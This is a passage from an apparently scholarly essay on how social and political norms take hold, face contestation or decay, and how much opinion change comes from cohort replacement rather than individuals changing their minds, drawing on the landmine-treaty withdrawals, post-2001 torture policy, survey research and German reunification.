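Five European members then left the treaty. Ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. All five governments gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, which started a six-month wait. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December, with Lithuania's on the 27th. Finland's followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian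 disarmament treaty.

All five countries cited the increased military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). The Finnish foreign ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* attributes the decision to "an assessment of Finland’s defence needs" and says that Finland remains committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

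The treaty doesn't allow a country to withdraw while it is at war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. At their December meeting, the remaining members rejected the suspension and expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, wording that New Zealand and four Latin American countries considered too weak. The same month, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American forces use mines without geographic limits.

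As of 2025, the five governments had not internalized the ban. They weighed the military value of mines against the reasons for giving them up, and people who have internalized a norm don't make that calculation. The ban still influenced them. They explained themselves, professed loyalty to its purpose and waited out the six months, even though they believed the danger was growing. The other 161 members stayed, but most of them have no comparable threat on their borders, so it is hard to know how many would keep to the ban under such a threat.

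### Whether fast change can go deep

The main objection to the idea that communities can change within years is that only compliance spreads so quickly, and the withdrawals strengthen this objection. During a cascade, people and governments copy others for safety, approval or a better marriage. They may stop if those rewards disappear or complying becomes more burdensome.

Finnemore and Sikkink's account of internalization suggests the reply that compliance comes early, and habit and professional training deepen it later. They borrow part of this idea from theories of European integration, in which officials who keep working together on technical problems develop a habit of trust and eventually identify with each other. The army of a state that has signed the mine ban might change in a similar way. It destroys its stocks, its planners design defences without mines, and its instructors stop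 teaching recruits to lay them. After twenty years, few officers would think of mines as an option. This reply concedes something to the generational view, since training works partly by filling an army with new people, but a military career is much shorter than an adult life.

Finland's experience suggests that habit isn't always enough to make a norm last. Its foreign ministry wrote that leaving the treaty would allow Finland to start planning the reintroduction of mines. So the military practice had lapsed, as the reply predicts, but the government still brought the option back.

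The end of footbinding was much more durable. Gates observed that it disappeared permanently while other customs governing women's lives changed unevenly. Once natural feet were normal, a family that went back to binding would have hurt its daughter and probably her marriage prospects, so parents were not tempted to resume it while the new habit took hold and their children grew up without binding. Land mines, by contrast, remain useful to a state with a dangerous neighbour no matter how many other states give them up, and Russia never joined the treaty.

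## The case that norms stay contested and can be lost as generations pass

Some scholars doubt that norms ever settle. They think people keep arguing about a norm for as long as it exists, and that a norm that looks settled may simply not have been seriously challenged lately. They disagree both with scholars who think deep acceptance takes a generation and with those who think it takes a few years, since both groups think norms eventually settle.

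### Arguments that never end

The political scientist Antje Wiener holds that people who live under a norm can always dispute what it means. *Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi 2019) uses her theory of contestation to rework Finnemore and Sikkink's third stage, internalization. Under the revised definition, people have internalized a norm when it has formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation. A restaurant smoking ban would roughly meet these conditions if it were law, diners expected each other to follow it, and each diner thought it right in light of her own experience. People who have internalized a norm in this sense don't have to comply automatically, and they continue to argue about what it means.

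What people argue about does change, though. Diners who quarrel over whether the ban covers e-cigarettes all accept that there is a ban. García Iommi thinks such disputes over how a norm applies account for much of what Finnemore and Sikkink attributed to habit. A diner who says each restaurant should make its own rule is disputing the norm itself, and even this may help to sustain it. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* argues that authoritarian great powers attack human-rights norms because they can't simply ignore them. Such attacks are good evidence that the norms exist, but weaker evidence that they protect anyone.

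García Iommi also adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or gives way to another. This is more realistic than a model that ends with everyone in agreement. But if people can go on arguing about an internalized norm, and sometimes break it, it is hard to say what would show that they had not internalized it. (Another critique, *Contestation 'all the way down'?* (2016), argues that Wiener starts from the instability of norms but ends up treating them as facts again.) The older definition is more useful for restraints that have to hold under pressure, because it at least directs attention to whether people start calculating.

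### Torture and assassination after 2001

American officials did start calculating after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2014), in *How Norms Die*, describes an internalized norm as a filter that keeps some options from coming up at all. When a norm dies, the filter fails, and Kutz lists four changes that mark the decline among policymakers:

1. Options that officials used to leave out start to come up in discussion.
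2. Officials stop treating the norm as absolute and weigh it against other considerations.
3. They discuss the norm and its enforcement mainly as obstacles to get around.
4. Nobody mentions the norm any more, even for show.

Before 2001, the American norm against torture looked secure. Police officers had routinely beaten suspects until the 1940s and 1950s, but by the end of the century such a beating caused a scandal. The United States ratified the UN Convention Against Torture in 1994 and made torture a federal crime. The military trained its interrogators not to coerce prisoners, and they took professional pride in getting information without force. Lawyers and staff also believed that American torture would put captured Americans at risk. Kutz estimates that the norm held for at least fifteen years. He admits that the Clinton administration secretly handed captives to allies who were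 willing to torture them, and he takes the secrecy as a sign that the norm had taken hold at home. But this also looks much like the third item on his own list.

After the attacks, the CIA and the Defense Department had two psychologists adapt a course that taught American soldiers to resist torture for use in interrogating prisoners. Justice Department lawyers led by John Yoo wrote memos to shield the interrogators from prosecution. The CIA used the techniques in Afghanistan and Poland, and they spread through Guantánamo to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Interrogators abused hundreds of detainees between 2002 and 2007, when the Bush administration shut the program down. President Obama formally banned such methods in January 2009.

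The norm against assassination gave way more slowly. President Ford had banned political assassination in 1976, after a congressional inquiry into CIA plots. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel still condemned Israel's targeted killings on television, and in a poll the next month 68% of Americans disapproved of them. The first reported American drone strike on an al-Qaeda suspect came in Yemen in 2002. The pace rose quickly from 2008, and by 2014 the United States had carried out roughly 390 strikes in Pakistan alone, while 66% of American voters supported drone strikes abroad. (The two polls asked about different countries' killings, so they exaggerate how far opinion moved.)

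Kutz blames what he calls the "utilitarianism of fear". Officials stopped choosing among permitted options and began to rank every option by how many American lives it might save. By that reasoning, a catastrophic enough threat can justify anything, even if the threat is unlikely. The old argument that treating prisoners well protects captured Americans no longer helped, since nobody expected al-Qaeda to reciprocate.

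He thinks democracies are especially vulnerable to this. Interrogators, military lawyers and FBI agents held the norm most firmly, because they had trained in it and expected to act consistently over a whole career. In a democracy, these professionals answer to civilian leaders, who answer to voters, and neither group shares the professional code. Democracies adopt humanitarian norms readily because their governments respond to public feeling, but for the same reason, frightened leaders can claim that the public interest overrides those norms.

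The polls fit only part of this explanation. In November 2001, 66% of Americans said they couldn't imagine a case in which they would support torturing terrorism suspects. In 2004, after the revelations about Abu Ghraib, only 32% said torture was never justified, and by 2009 the figure was 25%. The questions differed, but the order of events suggests that officials abandoned the norm before much of the public did. Officials may have feared voters' reaction to a second attack, but the public had not asked them to use torture.

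Other scholars dispute how secure the norms were to begin with, particularly the one against assassination. Trenta (2021) argues in *Death by Reinterpretation* that the Reagan administration had already made a concerted and largely successful effort to undermine Ford's ban. A response to Kutz in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2014) finds his account more convincing for torture than for assassination. Kutz considers whether both norms always contained an unspoken exception for emergencies, and answers that the laws and the training allowed none and that nobody publicly argued for one before 2001. But an unspoken exception would leave little trace until an emergency came. If there was one, many officials had never internalized the norm, and this went unnoticed during fifteen quiet years.

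On either reading, the norm against torture failed within months or a few years, among officials who had worked under it. The case is good evidence that a country can lose a norm, but it provides none that generational turnover causes the loss.

### Whether norms die

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think scholars are nearly always mistaken when they say a norm has died. They re-examine four norms that other scholars had described as dead or dying: the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the rule that states must declare war before they fight. They find that each had instead become obsolete, been replaced or been modified.

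Percy and Sandholtz have two main reasons for thinking that a norm disappears altogether only when the activity it regulates does. First, compliance is a poor measure of a norm's strength, because it goes up and down and a norm can survive a lot of rule-breaking. Second, norms belong to larger structures, and a damaged norm can recover while those structures stand. The ban on torture, for example, is tied to human-rights law and the laws of war.

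Obama's ban on torture supports Percy and Sandholtz, and Kutz also says that norms can lie dormant and revive. Much of the disagreement is about the word "die". Percy and Sandholtz use it to mean "cease to exist in any form", which few norms will ever do. Kutz asks whether the norm still guided the people making decisions, and for about five years it mostly didn't. The norm against torture may have survived in the world at large during those years, but that didn't help the detainees. Resilience is also more reassuring for some restraints than for others. A government can stop torturing people after five years, whereas a five-year lapse in the restraint on using nuclear weapons might leave little to recover.

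A norm can also be lost by being modified. The legal scholars Chafetz and Pozen (2019) studied the unwritten rules of American government and concluded that officials endanger them less by open defiance than by "decomposing" them, which means interpreting them in ways presented as compliant until they no longer constrain officials. Yoo's memos fit this description well, since the United States remained a party to the torture convention while its lawyers narrowed what counted as torture. The governments that left the land-mine ban, by contrast, gave formal notice. The political scientist Ryder McKeown is more concerned about open rejection. He suggests that claiming a norm no longer applies damages it more than breaking it and denying the breach, though Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012) expresses doubt that he has proved this.

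### When the witnesses die

Generational turnover could weaken a norm even without an emergency. Mannheim's theory implies that as the people who remember life before the norm die, their successors learn the rule without the experience behind it. They may then have less reason to follow it.

Research on collective memory supports the first half of the argument. In 1985, interviewers asked 1,410 American adults to name one or two national or world events from the previous fifty years that seemed especially important. Schuman and Scott (1989), in *Generations and Collective Memories*, found that different cohorts named different events, mostly from their own adolescence and early adulthood, and gave different kinds of reasons for their choices. Corning and Schuman, in *Generations and Collective Memory*, report the same pattern, with exceptions, in the United States and seven other countries.

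Schuman and Rodgers (2004), in *Cohorts, Chronology, and Collective Memories*, explain why learning about an event later differs from living through it. When President Kennedy was shot in 1963, nobody knew who was behind it or what would follow, and people talked it over anxiously. A student who watches footage of the shooting decades later already knows what happened next. Schuman and Rodgers also repeated an earlier survey twice, the second time just after the attacks of September 2001.

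| Share of Americans naming the event | 1985 | 2000–01 | After 11 September 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World War II | 26.0% | 19.7% | 28.2% |
| Vietnam War | 19.6% | 7.6% | 10.2% |
| Concern over nuclear war | 7.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Great Depression | 5.0% | 6.7% | 9.4% |

These figures don't follow the timetable of deaths. If one adult in sixty is replaced each year, a quarter of adults are new after fifteen years. Suppose none of the new adults mentioned nuclear war and those who died had been as likely to mention it as anyone else. The share would then have fallen from 7.0% to about 5.3%, but it fell to 1.1%. Most of the people who stopped mentioning nuclear war were therefore still alive, and the end of the Cold War had presumably reassured them. Memories can also come back, as those of World War II did when the country was attacked again. (Respondents could name only two events, so a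 fall in the table may mean that something newer came to mind first, and not that people had forgotten.)

There is much less evidence for the second half of the argument, that a norm weakens once people forget the reasons for it. No one alive remembers legal slavery in the United States, yet hardly anyone proposes to bring it back. Forgetting is probably more dangerous when breaking the norm is tempting, because someone who knows only the rule will struggle to answer a good argument for breaking it. The closest thing to a direct test is to compare older and younger people's views on using nuclear weapons.

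### A model of slow loss

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) offers a simple way to work out how fast a norm could fade between parents and children. Let q be the share of adults who hold the norm, and suppose every adult has one child. Parents who hold the norm pass it on directly with probability d1, and parents who don't hold it pass on their own attitude with probability d2. A child who doesn't take after her parent copies an adult at random.

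Children can then cross over in either direction:

- norm-holders' children who end up without the norm: q × (1 − d1) × (1 − q)
- other parents' children who pick it up: (1 − q) × (1 − d2) × q

Subtracting the losses from the gains leaves

change in q per generation = q(1 − q)(d1 − d2)

Whether the norm spreads or shrinks depends only on which parents are better at passing on their view. Suppose 90% of adults hold a norm, but they take it for granted and seldom mention it, so d1 is only 0.4. The other 10% have had to think about their position and teach it more energetically, so d2 is 0.7. The change in the first generation is 0.9 × 0.1 × (−0.3), a loss of 2.7 percentage points. The norm's share falls to about 75% after four generations and just under half after eight, which is roughly 240 years if a generation lasts thirty.

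The loss is hardest to see at the start. A fall of 2.7 points over thirty years is less than one point a decade, which is too small to distinguish from chance in an ordinary opinion poll. A norm could decline throughout a person's life without that person ever seeing a survey that showed it.

If parents' chances of passing on their attitudes directly are fixed, the less successful attitude eventually disappears. Bisin and Verdier think parents adjust their effort. Parents in a large majority make less effort because their children will probably pick up the majority view anyway, while parents in a minority try harder. In the 2023 version of their model, published in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, a parent's chance of passing on her attitude directly is the share of adults who disagree with her, multiplied by how much she minds having a child who disagrees.

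Suppose norm-holders mind three times as much as the others, 0.6 against 0.2. When 90% hold the norm, d1 is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and d2 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the norm loses ground even though its supporters care more. The decline stops at 75%, where both probabilities are 0.15. Such a norm never vanishes or becomes universal. If parents in the majority instead try harder than those in the minority, perhaps because schools and neighbours back them up, the population in the model moves towards agreement.

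The model leaves out laws, shocks and adults who change their minds, all of which mattered in the American torture case. It also suits some norms better than others. Officers learn restraint in war mostly from instructors, so the probabilities d1 and d2 would have to describe staff colleges, where they are hard to measure. The model does show that a norm can decline without opposition or a crisis, because most people think it no longer needs teaching.

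### Acceptance, ritual and loss

Generational turnover can deepen acceptance of a norm, as Mannheim's theory suggests. It can also reduce the norm to a ritual that newcomers observe without caring about its purpose, or the norm can disappear.

| | Deeper acceptance | Empty ritual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in quiet times | People comply | People comply | Compliance falls, or continues only because nobody is tempted |
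| What young people tell pollsters | They support the norm | They support the norm | They support it less than older people do |
| Private discussion | The forbidden option doesn't come up | It comes up once the stakes rise, and the norm is an obstacle | It is one option among others |
| When breaking the norm would pay | Most people still refuse | People look for a reading that permits it | People break it and see nothing to explain |

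Compliance and ordinary polls can't separate the first two columns. Asking people for their reasons doesn't help much, because someone who has always taken a norm for granted may never have needed a reason for it. Records of private discussion are better evidence, and Kutz's four changes are what to look for in them, but governments often keep such records closed for decades. Researchers can get an answer sooner with a survey that makes the norm progressively harder to uphold, for example by describing a case in which breaking it would save a hundred lives, then a thousand. If younger cohorts profess the norm as firmly as older ones but give it up when fewer lives would be saved, turnover is producing ritual. The survey has to follow the same cohorts over time, since young people may become firmer with age.

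A single national average could still hide differences between groups. A poll taken in the summer of 2001 would probably have found American interrogators, military lawyers, civilian officials and the public all opposed to torture. In the years that followed, many interrogators and military lawyers resisted it, but civilian officials hired lawyers to get around the ban, and much of the public gave up its professed opposition within three years.

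## Do people change their minds or get replaced?

In 1973, about 65% of Americans said they would vote for a law letting homeowners refuse to sell to someone because of race. Downey reports in *You Would Choose Now* that fewer than 20% did by 2024. Support fell by roughly a point a year, slow enough for cohort replacement alone to have caused it, but many adults may have changed their minds too. To find out which happened, sociologists use repeated surveys, which put the same question to a new sample each time, and panels, which question the same people each time.

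### Splitting a trend in two

A common method for repeated surveys is the linear decomposition that the sociologist Glen Firebaugh set out in 1989. A researcher pools all the surveys and fits a regression:

support = constant + w × survey year + r × birth year

The coefficient w is the yearly rise in support among people born in the same year. The coefficient r is the gap in support between people born a year apart who answer the same survey. Multiplying each coefficient by the change in the average of its variable gives the two parts of the trend:

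- within-cohort change = w × years between the first and last surveys
- cohort replacement = r × rise in the average birth year of adults

Suppose researchers survey adults about a smoking ban in 2000 and 2020, and the regression gives a w of 0.4 points and an r of 0.5 points. The average adult was born in 1955 in the first survey and in 1973 in the second, a difference of 18 years rather than 20 because the population has aged. Within-cohort change then contributed 0.4 × 20 = 8 points and replacement 0.5 × 18 = 9 points, for a total rise of 17 points.

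This calculation can't separate the effect of age from the effects of calendar year and birth year. If these three yearly effects are again a, p and c, then w equals p + a and r equals c − a. If people become stricter as they get older, a is negative, which lowers w and raises r. Some of the apparent difference between generations is then a difference between young and old.

### A fast change and a slow one

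In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) applied Firebaugh's method to the General Social Survey, which has sampled American adults since 1972. The share who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

| Period | Total change (points) | Within-cohort change | Cohort replacement |
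|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 (57%) | 4.9 (29%) |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 (79%) | 8.2 (31%) |
| Whole period | 47.0 | 27.2 (58%) | 17.4 (37%) |

From 2002 to 2018, opinion within birth cohorts rose by 1.31 points a year (w), or 21.0 points over the sixteen years. Support was 0.56 points higher for each later birth year (r), and the average birth year rose by between fourteen and fifteen years, so generational replacement added 8.2 points. The two shares of the total change don't add up to exactly 100% because opinion did not move in perfectly straight lines.

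Most of the change since 1991 therefore took place within cohorts. The speed alone suggests this, since acceptance rose by 1.9 points a year after 2004, and replacing one adult in sixty each year could add at most 1.7.

The earliest period is harder to interpret. Kranjac and Wagmiller think more tolerant cohorts were already arriving, but existing cohorts became less tolerant and cancelled out the gain. However, w was −0.26 points a year and r was +0.28, almost exactly what we would see if all generations had the same views and people became stricter with age. Ageing alone can't explain the later periods, because w and r were both positive and ageing would give them opposite signs.

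Replacement also reflects more than when people grew up. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, the replacement part for the whole period shrank by 46%, while the within-cohort part changed by only 6%.

Opinion on interracial marriage seems to have changed mostly through replacement. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that over 40% of American adults supported a law against such marriages in 1972. Thirty years later the view had become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, a set of lecture slides by Vaisey (2023), attributes about 85% of this change to cohort replacement.

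Vaisey's 85% is not comparable with the 37% in the table, because he did not use Firebaugh's method. His model adjusts for age and compares how much opinion varies between birth cohorts with how much it varies between survey years. This tends to favour cohorts, because birth years in these surveys span more than a century and survey years span less than half a century.

Most of the change in average support for same-sex relationships between 2002 and 2018 came from people of all ages changing their views in the same direction, but birth year is still a better guide than interview year to what a particular person thinks. Expected support would differ by 28 points (50 × 0.56) between two people born fifty years apart and interviewed on the same day, and by 21 points between two people born in the same year but interviewed in 2002 and 2018.

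### Hundreds of questions at once

The same caution applies to the broadest study of American trends, Hout's *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (2022). It covered 283 questions that the General Social Survey had asked at least four times over twenty years or more. Hout grouped birth years so that there were as many cohorts as surveys, then compared how well cohort and survey year predicted the answers. Differences between cohorts were larger than differences between survey years for 195 of the questions, or 69%.

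Hout's individual trends are more informative than this total. In the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought sex before marriage was always wrong, while 51% of those born in 1954 thought it was not wrong at all. Neither group's views changed much afterwards, so the national average shifted as the older group died. Support for legalizing marijuana fell in every cohort during the 1980s, then rose from 17% of adults in 1987 to 67% in 2018. Opinion on defence spending changed even faster. The share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on its military rose from 11% as the Vietnam War was ending to 60% by 1980, and had fallen again a few years later.

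Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more*, looked for a characteristic of topics that might explain such differences. They used 56 questions from the World Values Survey, asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They asked 802 people in those countries how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were rated among the hardest to discuss in most of the countries.

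For each question and country, the researchers measured how much of the variation in answers birth cohort alone could explain, then how much it could explain if each cohort's average could also rise or fall steadily over time. The first figure divided by the second is near 1 if cohorts hardly changed and near 0 if all cohorts changed together. This ratio tended to be roughly 0.15 higher for each standard deviation increase in a topic's difficulty. Opinions on harder topics had not changed more or less overall, but more of their change came from cohort replacement. Opinions about raising children and confidence in institutions more often changed within cohorts. For example, confidence in Argentina's courts shifted around the time of the trials of its military dictatorship.

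American views of homosexuality score about 0.67 on this measure, which makes the change look mainly generational, but Kranjac and Wagmiller found that most of it occurred within cohorts. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the wide range of birth years. Comparisons between topics are safer because the same measure applies to all of them.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suggest two reasons for the pattern. Sensitive opinions may be central to how people see the world, or people may seldom hear others' views on sensitive topics and so have little reason to reconsider their own. The second reason resembles Kuran's account of hidden opinions, but it leads to slower change because private doubts never build into a cascade if nobody voices them. The study's data can't separate the two explanations, and the effect is modest.

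### Following the same people

Repeated surveys show averages, and an average can stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions. Panels, which survey the same people again, can detect these changes. But people often give a different answer two years later without having changed their minds, because they misread the question or were in a different mood.

Kiley and Vaisey found a way to distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones with three interviews. Suppose a woman rates a smoking ban at 4 out of 7 in the first interview and 6 in the second. If she has changed her mind, the best guess for the third interview is 6. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, her first answer is as informative as her second, and the best guess is about 5. Across a whole panel, the test is to estimate

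third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

In Kiley and Vaisey's test, a φ close to 1 means people keep their new answers (active updating), and a φ close to 0.5 means they return to an old baseline (settled dispositions). Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from General Social Survey panels between 2006 and 2014, with interviews about two years apart. About 40% of the questions showed no lasting change, and most of the others showed only a little.

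In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the exercise with a statistical technique that makes fuller use of all three answers. Treating each question in each panel separately gave them 536 three-wave datasets. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and active updating in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars and kept a gun at home. The gun result is reassuring, because someone who buys a gun normally still has it two years later.

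These results fit the generational view well, but they are less decisive than they seem from the percentages. Each panel followed roughly a thousand people for four years. If 1% of adults permanently changed their minds each year, only about 4% would do so during a panel, and the test could easily miss them. Over forty years, the same rate could change the minds of up to 40%, a shift as large as many of the trends researchers want to explain.

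The test is also better at detecting people who change relative to each other than people who all change together. One version of the settled-dispositions model allows the average answer to move between interviews, so if every adult had become slightly more tolerant at once, the dataset would have counted as settled. But little of this can have happened between 2006 and 2014, because a model with no change of any kind fitted 83% of the datasets acceptably.

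*Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used six longer panels from Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, some of which followed people for decades. Lersch modelled each person's responses as a separate straight line that could slope up or down over the years. Of 428 measures, 297 fitted this model of gradual lasting change better, and 112 fitted a model of settled dispositions better. He concluded that people go on changing throughout their lives.

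The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lersch's respondents changed by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Even if everyone moved in the same direction, that would raise support for a norm that half of people support by about three percentage points a decade. In the earlier example, where support was 60 points higher among entrants than among leavers, replacement raised it by ten points a decade.

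Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that nearly all adults change a little, so researchers should measure how much that change matters instead of asking whether it happens. They combined Lersch's panels with the General Social Survey's and analysed 609 questions. After setting aside random variation, they calculated what share of the remaining differences in answers came from people changing during the panel rather than from differences that existed when it began. The median share was about 9% and the highest was 26%. Shares were highest for questions about particular leaders, life satisfaction and personal finances, and among the lowest for religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties.

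This is good evidence that adult change explains little of why people disagree with each other, but weaker evidence about why a society's average opinion changes. Suppose all adults move steadily in the same direction by half a standard deviation during a long panel, enough to raise support for a norm from 50% to 69%. They would still differ from each other as much as before, and the change would account for only about 2% of the variation that Edelmann and colleagues measure. Their baseline also includes any change in people's opinions before the first interview, including half a century of adult life for a 70-year-old.

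### East Germans after reunification

German reunification let economists study what happens when the rules change for everybody at once. East Germans had lived under communism for up to 45 years when West German institutions replaced their own in 1990. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a panel survey in which people said, in 1997 and 2002, who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care.

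In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to say that this was mainly the state's job. The gap was much wider among the old than among the young, as we would expect if living under communism had caused it. By 2002 the East-West gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. At that pace it would close 11 to 35 years after the 1997 survey. Adding the seven years between reunification and that survey, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that full convergence would take 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations.

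To find out how much of the narrowing came from people changing their minds, they repeated the analysis with only those who had answered in both years, which excluded replacement. The narrowing was about 35% smaller on average, so they attributed roughly a third of the original narrowing to replacement and two-thirds to changed minds. The split is approximate because the reduction ranged from nothing to 63% across the five questions.

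Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) added answers from 2017 and found that convergence had slowed sharply, contrary to the forecast's assumption of a steady pace. Views on helping the unemployed were still on course to converge by about 2025. But at the pace of 2002 to 2017, the gap over support for the sick would take another 98 years to close, and the gap over care would take 208. Among people who answered in all three years, there was no significant further convergence after 2002. The gap on unemployment narrowed by 6.8 points in the full sample but by only 0.5 points in this group, so nearly all the later convergence came from replacement.

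Replacement may not finish the job either. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families and the old, although they had never lived under communism. Being born in an eastern state made no measurable difference once the researchers allowed for the parents' origin. Mannheim's "fresh contact" would lead one to expect young people to absorb the system around them, but on these questions they partly absorbed their parents' system instead. (This part of the study covered fewer than 900 people, and the differences on the other three questions could be due to chance.)

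### When adults change their minds

The East German results suggest that a sudden change in institutions can change adults' views quickly at first, but that those who still disagree after that mostly keep theirs. Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change among people aged 18 to 30, on prominent issues such as gay marriage, and in behaviour that other people can see. In the 2021 analysis, half of the datasets on religious behaviour such as churchgoing showed lasting change, compared with about a tenth or less of those on gender roles and social trust. Churchgoers meet people who expect them back the following week, whereas nobody checks whether they still hold the opinions they gave an interviewer.

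Prominence alone can't be enough to shift opinion. Americans have argued about abortion for half a century, yet it ranks 237th among Hout's 283 questions for total change. Opinion on same-sex relationships may have moved because more people came to know an openly gay friend or relative, because campaigners began to speak of equal rights instead of sexual morality, or because states legalized same-sex marriage. Kranjac and Wagmiller consider all three plausible but could not test them separately. Acceptance rose by nine points between 2014 and 2018, around the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, but that was not much faster than in the previous ten years, so the timing is only weak evidence that the law had an effect.

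Adults therefore seem most likely to change their minds when they have new experiences that bear directly on the question, and when others notice and reward the change. This conclusion rests partly on hindsight. Inglehart used generational replacement in 1971 to predict which opinions would change, but nobody has yet used these conditions to do the same.

### From public opinion to state restraint

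Hardly any of this evidence concerns restraints on governments, and the closest survey questions give mixed results. Civil-liberties questions are about whether a community should let an atheist or a communist give a speech, teach in a college or have a book in the public library. Supporting these rights is like following a norm of restraint, because it means not using a power against someone you may dislike. These attitudes are among the most settled. A model in which people update their views rarely fitted them in Vaisey and Kiley's panels, and in Hout's data support for an atheist's rights grew almost entirely from one cohort to the next.

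Opinion on armed force is much less settled. Support for military spending rose in the 1970s, and the share of Americans who ruled out torture fell steeply within three years of the September 2001 attacks. People may therefore form their general principles early and still change their minds about applying them when they feel threatened. Opinion on force is probably the better guide to support for a restraint on a weapon, and it suggests that such support can be won or lost well within a generation.

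A survey respondent also risks nothing by approving of a norm, whereas an official who upholds one may have to give up a military advantage. Officials are also a small group whose views may differ from the public's average. Edelmann and colleagues found that for more than 80% of the American questions, lasting change played a smaller part among college graduates than among other people. If the same is true of officials, most of whom have degrees, their views may be harder to shift than the public's once they have left university, though an opinion survey is a poor substitute for studying officials at work.

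Finally, pollsters tend to stop asking about a norm once it becomes uncontroversial, as they did with laws against interracial marriage. So their data cover the years when support for a norm grows, but rarely the later years when people might come to take it for granted.

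## How quickly turnover changes the views of decision-makers

A government can replace its officials much faster than the adult population turns over. Elite turnover, the replacement of the leaders, officials, officers and scientists who make the relevant decisions, might therefore establish a norm among decision-makers while much of the public remains unpersuaded. But new officials are usually middle-aged, so if the research on formative years is right, most of them settled their views decades before they were appointed.

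### Young posts, old views

Suppose people in a ministry stay in their posts for five years on average, and each is equally likely to leave in any year. After t years,

share of posts that have changed hands = 1 − e^(−t/5)

Half the posts have new holders after 3.5 years, and 90% do after 11.5 years. A population in which adult life lasts 60 years takes 54 years to replace 90% of its members.

Now suppose the ministry appoints everyone at 45, and people form their views at about 20. Each appointee's views then date from 25 years earlier. (The Reagan Foundation's *How the Post 911 Generation Views American Power* puts the most influential ages at 14 to 24, which would make the lag 21 to 31 years.) If a war in year 0 gives a new outlook to everyone aged 20 or under, and nobody older changes their mind, the new outlook spreads like this:

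| Years since the war | Share of adults with the new outlook | Share of officials with the new outlook |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 0% |
| 25 | 42% | 0% |
| 30 | 50% | 63% |
| 37 | 62% | 91% |

Officials' views lag behind the public's for about 28 years and then overtake them. The delay comes almost entirely from the age at which officials are appointed, so an employer that hires people at 25, as an AI company might, would lag by only five years.

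Turnover is less regular in real governments. An election can empty hundreds of posts in a week, while Andrei Gromyko was Soviet foreign minister for 28 years. Appointees also differ in age, so one government can contain several generations. *The Vietnam War and Lessons of History*, in The National Interest, describes three that the journalist James Mann found in Barack Obama's foreign-policy team. The first wanted no repeat of Vietnam, the second thought the first had made Democrats look weak, and the third, which was younger, thought both had overreacted.

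### Arrival, selection and persuasion

Views within a ministry can change because a younger generation arrives, because a leader selects people who already agree with her, or because current officials change their minds. An outsider may see only that policy has changed, and not which of these caused it.

Choosing officials for their views can change opinion among them much faster than generational turnover. Suppose 30% of officials, and 30% of the people qualified to replace them, support a new restraint. If the minister who appoints them ignores candidates' views, support stays at 30% however quickly posts change hands. If she appoints only supporters, support reaches 65% in three and a half years and 93% in eleven and a half, even though nobody has changed their mind and the candidates are no younger than before.

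Researchers can sometimes tell these processes apart. Officials who arrive as part of a new generation think like other people their age, while those a leader selects for their views differ from their contemporaries. When officials are persuaded, the same people give different answers than they did before. The professional training that Finnemore and Sikkink emphasize is harder to classify, because a staff college teaches its students but also attracts and admits a particular kind of person.

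### Waiting for opponents to die

Planck thought that a new scientific truth prevails once its opponents have died and younger people have grown up with it, rather than because the opponents change their minds. Studies of revolutionary ideas had found little evidence that established scientists accept them more slowly than novices do. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) instead studied everyday research, asking what happens to a field when an eminent scientist dies.

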